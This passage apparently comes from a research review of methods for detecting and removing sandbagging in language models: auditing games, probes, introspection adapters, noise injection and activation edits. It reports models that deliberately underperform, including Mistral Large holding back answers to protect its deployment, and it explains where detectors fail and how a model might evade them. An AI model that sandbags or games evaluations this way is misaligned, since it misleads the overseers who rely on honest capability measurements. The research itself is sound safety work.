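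Another of Cacioli's studies, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), compared six ways of telling two Llama models to do badly. A vague instruction lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 38.4% to 29.9% and left its answers spread almost evenly over the ten answer positions. Under the most demanding instruction, which was to work out the right answer and then choose another, Llama-3-8B chose option I 99.9% of the time. It did the same when the prompt contained no question. With the standard instruction to sandbag, the models favoured one position but still did better on questions they could normally answer.

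An uneven spread of answers is therefore a good reason to inspect a test, and checking for one takes almost no effort. An even spread is only weak evidence that a model tried its best, since even a vague instruction to do badly can produce one. A more capable model would probably not need a shortcut as crude as favoring certain answer options. Cacioli doesn't know how often honest models would cause false alarms, for example under a stressful prompt.

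### The auditing game

The most demanding trial of detection methods so far is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, difficult science questions, capture-the-flag hacking and tic-tac-toe.

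The two sandbaggers were password-locked, so the red team could prove that each could do better. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits to confuse the blue team. The percentages in the table are the blue team's final estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
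| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests by imitating a much smaller model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest; sometimes switched language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team had the weights, the full prompts and a small model known to be honest, but it was not allowed to compare the five models with one another. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could do anything else except train the models. It classified only Oak correctly, and its report said that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 solved examples per test. It then classified Cedar and Maple correctly but changed its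 mind about Oak. The team's estimates are probably more extreme than its real beliefs, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.

The blue team and its AI assistants read the models' answers, looking for mistakes that seemed deliberate. They found none in Cedar, whose wrong answers looked like those of a weak model, but they found many in honest models. Yew, a small model working at full ability, aroused suspicion by repeating commands that had already failed. One AI assistant thought Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions was suspicious because it was so close to half.

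Reading the answers can catch careless sandbagging. In an easier practice game, where the red team made little effort to hide it, this exposed one of two sandbaggers and caused no false alarms.

The team changed the prompt, trying worked examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Honest models often improved as much as sandbagging ones, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. Cedar gained less than Yew. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so the trusted model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal.

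**Probing for deception.** A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The team trained probes to distinguish a model pretending to be honest from one pretending to be dishonest. Cedar's readings were clearly raised on many tests, which was the best evidence available in the first phase. But double negatives also set off the probes, causing false alarms for Baobab. Oak's probes didn't work at all, and the team rightly discarded them after they failed a check in which it had told Oak to sandbag. Maple looked suspicious because the team had compared it with too narrow a sample of ordinary conversations. Because of these problems, the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on Cedar's readings.

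The team fine-tuned each model on a single Claude-written solution to a task from the relevant test. This brought out Cedar's full ability. The team ran out of time to try the same on Oak's hacking tasks, but after the game Taylor and colleagues found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

The training example had to come from the right kind of task. Training Cedar on a science question also raised its hacking score by 17 points, because Cedar sandbagged on a broad range of tasks. Training Oak on reasoning or programming did not raise its hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help with either sandbagger and lowered most scores.

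### Why honest models cause false alarms

Single-example training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. An honest model may also do better after seeing a solution, because it learns what kind of answer the test requires or learns to work more carefully. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, and the trusted small model gained ten on some reasoning tasks. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so almost any model could win by copying the moves in the example. The team also picked the stage of training with the highest score, which makes every improvement look somewhat larger.

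The gain from training can also overstate how much ability was hidden. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, but training raised it by about 35, so most of the gain from training was not ability hidden by the lock.

False alarms matter less when setting an upper bound on a model's capability than when claiming that it failed deliberately, because the higher score is evidence of capability whatever caused the gain. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus on removing possible sandbagging, although they still want better detection to find out whether it happens.

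### Getting a model to report on itself

Evaluators could ask a model whether it sandbags. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B, the ordinary model that the red team used to make Cedar and Oak, wrongly answered yes to three of them, and a smaller Llama model wrongly answered yes to six. Three other ordinary models never wrongly answered yes. A yes from a Llama model is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging unless evaluators know how often related models that don't sandbag also answer yes.

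In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known habit, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that made each copy describe its own habit when asked. Evaluators can attach the same adapter to another model made from Llama-3.3-70B and ask what its habits are.

With the adapter attached, Cedar and Oak reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses. Models that had other bad habits but did not sandbag reported it in 15.8%. Neither Cedar nor Oak described exactly what it did. Shenoy and colleagues present this as a signal where existing methods had found none, which slightly understates the auditing game's results, since training on one example had exposed Cedar.

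A single response is weak evidence of whether a model is sandbagging. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,145 models that failed the hacking test (8.7%) were sandbagging. At these rates, a response that mentions sandbagging would raise the probability of sandbagging to 16.7%, and one that doesn't would lower it only to 7.1%. Asking many questions would help if the false-alarm rate were known and similar across models, but two sandbaggers are too few to predict the rate for a third.

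The adapter also works only on relatives of the model it was trained for, so a developer with a new frontier model would have to make its own copies of that model with known habits. If the new model was already sandbagging before the developer made the copies, the adapter might treat the sandbagging as normal. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two other habits. The adapter reported them 22% to 26% of the time when they were added later, but only 8% to 10% of the time when they were there from the start.

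### Adding noise to the weights

If a model is already doing its best, random changes to its weights can do little to improve its score. A sandbagging model has to do something extra, such as recognise the test and hold back the right answer. Small random changes may break this extra step before they damage the ability itself, and the score then goes up.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) tested about 500 noisy versions of each model, using five random patterns at 100 strengths. The ratio of the best noisy score to the original score averaged between 1.00 and 1.14 when models were trying. When a prompt told them to fail, the ratio was significantly higher for all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, ranging from 1.18 to more than 10.

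The largest ratios exaggerate the effect. A ratio of 10.3 is possible only if the original score was below 10%. The benchmark in that case consists mostly of four-option questions, on which guessing gives about 25%, so the prompt had pushed the model far below chance. Noise that only made its answers random would have more than doubled the score without revealing any knowledge, so evaluators should check that the noisy score is well above chance.

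That problem doesn't affect the most interesting case, in which Mistral Large had to work out answers to school mathematics problems. It was instructed to do its best, but then read a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it scored too well. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems, and wrote in its reasoning that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment. Two noisy versions solved all 30 and didn't mention the note's incentive.

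Noise was much less effective on the models from the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tests where Cedar or Oak was sandbagging, and 1.04 where the models were performing well. Noise also raised some scores after passwords had unlocked the models, so it may have been correcting ordinary weak elicitation.

The ratio can't be computed for the model that captured no flags, because that would mean dividing by zero, but a single flag captured by a noisy version would still be informative. If no noisy version captures one, evaluators learn little, because a long hacking task needs many correct steps in a row. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that noise may damage such fragile abilities before it disrupts the sandbagging.

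### Finding and editing the intent to fail

Random noise affects all of a model's activity. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (August 2026), Tan, Le and Williams-King tried to change only the part that carries the intent to sandbag.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each piece of text, and every layer reads the list and adds to it. Tan and colleagues propose that the early layers of a sandbagging model write the intent to underperform along one direction in this list, and that a later layer uses it to choose an answer. They compare the intent to a sticky note on an exam sheet. Erasing the note helps only after the student has finished writing it and before the student uses it to choose an answer.

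To find the direction, they ran each model on 40 questions in two states, one honest and one sandbagging. They averaged the internal activity in each state and took the difference. If h is the current activity, v the direction (scaled to length 1) and t the average honest value along it, the edit is

h → h + (t − h·v)v.

Suppose the honest value is 2 and the current value is −3. The edit adds 5 along that direction and leaves everything else alone.

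The edit should work at any layer between where the model last writes the intent and where it first settles on an answer. If the edit is made earlier, later layers can write the intent again, and if it is made later, the answer is already stored elsewhere. In one Llama-3-8B model, the writing peaked at layer 15 and the model settled on its answer near layer 22, while a single edit worked at any layer from 11 to 19. That range only roughly matches the predicted window, but over all 33 runs without circuit-breaking, the layer where the writing peaked correlated strongly with the best layer to edit (0.84).

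Tan and colleagues measured how much of the gap between sandbagging and honest scores the edit closed. If a model scores 90% when honest, 10% when sandbagging and 80% after the edit, the edit has recovered 70 of the 80 lost points, or 87.5%. They counted a recovery of 70% or more as a success. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice science questions.

| How the model came to sandbag | Runs recovered by editing one layer |
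|---|---|
| Prompt | 3 of 3 |
| Fine-tuning | 12 of 15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13 of 15 |
| Circuit-breaking | 0 of 15 |

The first three rows total 28 of 33, with a median recovery of 96%. Some of the failures fit the theory. In one, the model kept writing the intent after it had begun to settle on an answer, so there was no window between the two. One edit recovered 44% of the gap, and editing five layers recovered 76%.

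Circuit-breaking changes the whole internal state at many layers, so the intent and the wrong answer develop together and no single edit can separate them. Tan and colleagues did restore these models' scores by replaying the internal traces left by the password. That has almost the same effect as typing the password, so it is little help to an evaluator who doesn't know whether there is one. But traces of a wrong password in the same format worked just as well, which suggests that these locks respond to a general kind of text rather than an exact string.

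The method is hard to use in a real evaluation mainly because it needs examples of the model behaving honestly. An evaluator who had such examples, and knew they were honest, would already have the score the method is meant to recover. The edit might still be useful if the model is honest on some tasks and sandbags on others of the same kind, since a direction found on one set of science questions also worked on another. Without examples known to be honest, a failed edit could mean that the model isn't sandbagging, that the direction was wrong, or that the intent isn't stored along a single direction.

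### From model organisms to natural sandbagging

Nearly all these results come from models that researchers told or trained to fail. Some lessons carry over better than others.

If a real model begins to capture flags after noise or a single example, it already had most of the ability, whether or not it failed for the same reason as Cedar. Cedar's success at avoiding suspicion shows that a model can hide an ability without leaving signs in its answers. It doesn't show that natural sandbagging would be so well hidden, because the red team trained the habit into Cedar directly. A model that decided for itself to fail would probably have to reason about when and how to do so, and today evaluators could often read that reasoning.

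Of the game's results, the detection rates are the least likely to hold outside the game. Taylor and Bloom, two of the game's organisers, think in their commentary *auditing games for sandbagging paper* that their models may have been unrealistically hard to detect and unrealistically easy to unlock. Cedar may have answered like a weaker model by reflex, without knowing that it was underperforming. A model that knew it was underperforming might be easier to catch with probes or questions. It might also resist elicitation, for instance by performing well whenever it suspected that it was in training and sandbagging again afterwards.

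Evaluators of a real model also lack the ground truth that these experiments rely on. Haroen and colleagues point out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means performing below a capability that perhaps nobody knows. Their experiment with Kimi therefore tested only whether the model was willing to sandbag.

### Whether several negative tests are enough

Combining tests can catch more deliberate failures. In *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, one test caught 16 of 20 people who were faking and another caught 14. Together they caught 18, and neither flagged anyone who was honest. If the tests had missed people independently, together they would have caught about 19 on average.

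The loss from overlap can be much greater with sandbagging models. Of the 1,145 models that failed the hacking test, 100 failed on purpose. Suppose evaluators run three more tests, each of which catches half the sandbaggers and never flags an honest model. If the tests are independent, 12 or 13 sandbaggers pass all three, and a model that passes has a 1.2% chance of being a sandbagger. But suppose 40 of the 100 imitate weakness so well that none of the tests can catch them. Each test can still catch half of all the sandbaggers by catching 50 of the other 60. About 40 sandbaggers now pass all three, and the chance that a passing model is a sandbagger rises to 3.7%. More tests of the same kind would hardly lower it.

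Tests that rely only on answers are likely to overlap in this way, because a perfect imitator would pass them all, by Mahran's theorem on exact imitation. Probes and noise can fail for other reasons, so they add some evidence, but their results on Cedar and Oak are too uneven to justify a large reduction.

Training on examples from the same kind of task can bring out an ability even if no one has identified the model as a sandbagger. If it worked on 95% of the remaining sandbaggers, the chance would fall from 3.7% to about 0.2%. The auditing game is too small to support that success rate, because two recoveries out of two are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 22%, which would leave the chance at 2.9%. Earlier experiments on password-locked models add many more recoveries, but they tested the same artificial kind of sandbagging.

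Evaluators can therefore treat a failure as real after several negative tests if they can accept a remaining risk of a few percent that it was deliberate. To claim a much lower risk, they need good training on the same kind of task, and controls that include models whose sandbagging is hard to remove. For open-ended work such as research, they may have neither correct examples to train on nor a reliable way to grade the results. The obvious substitute is training on easier tasks, which failed on Oak.
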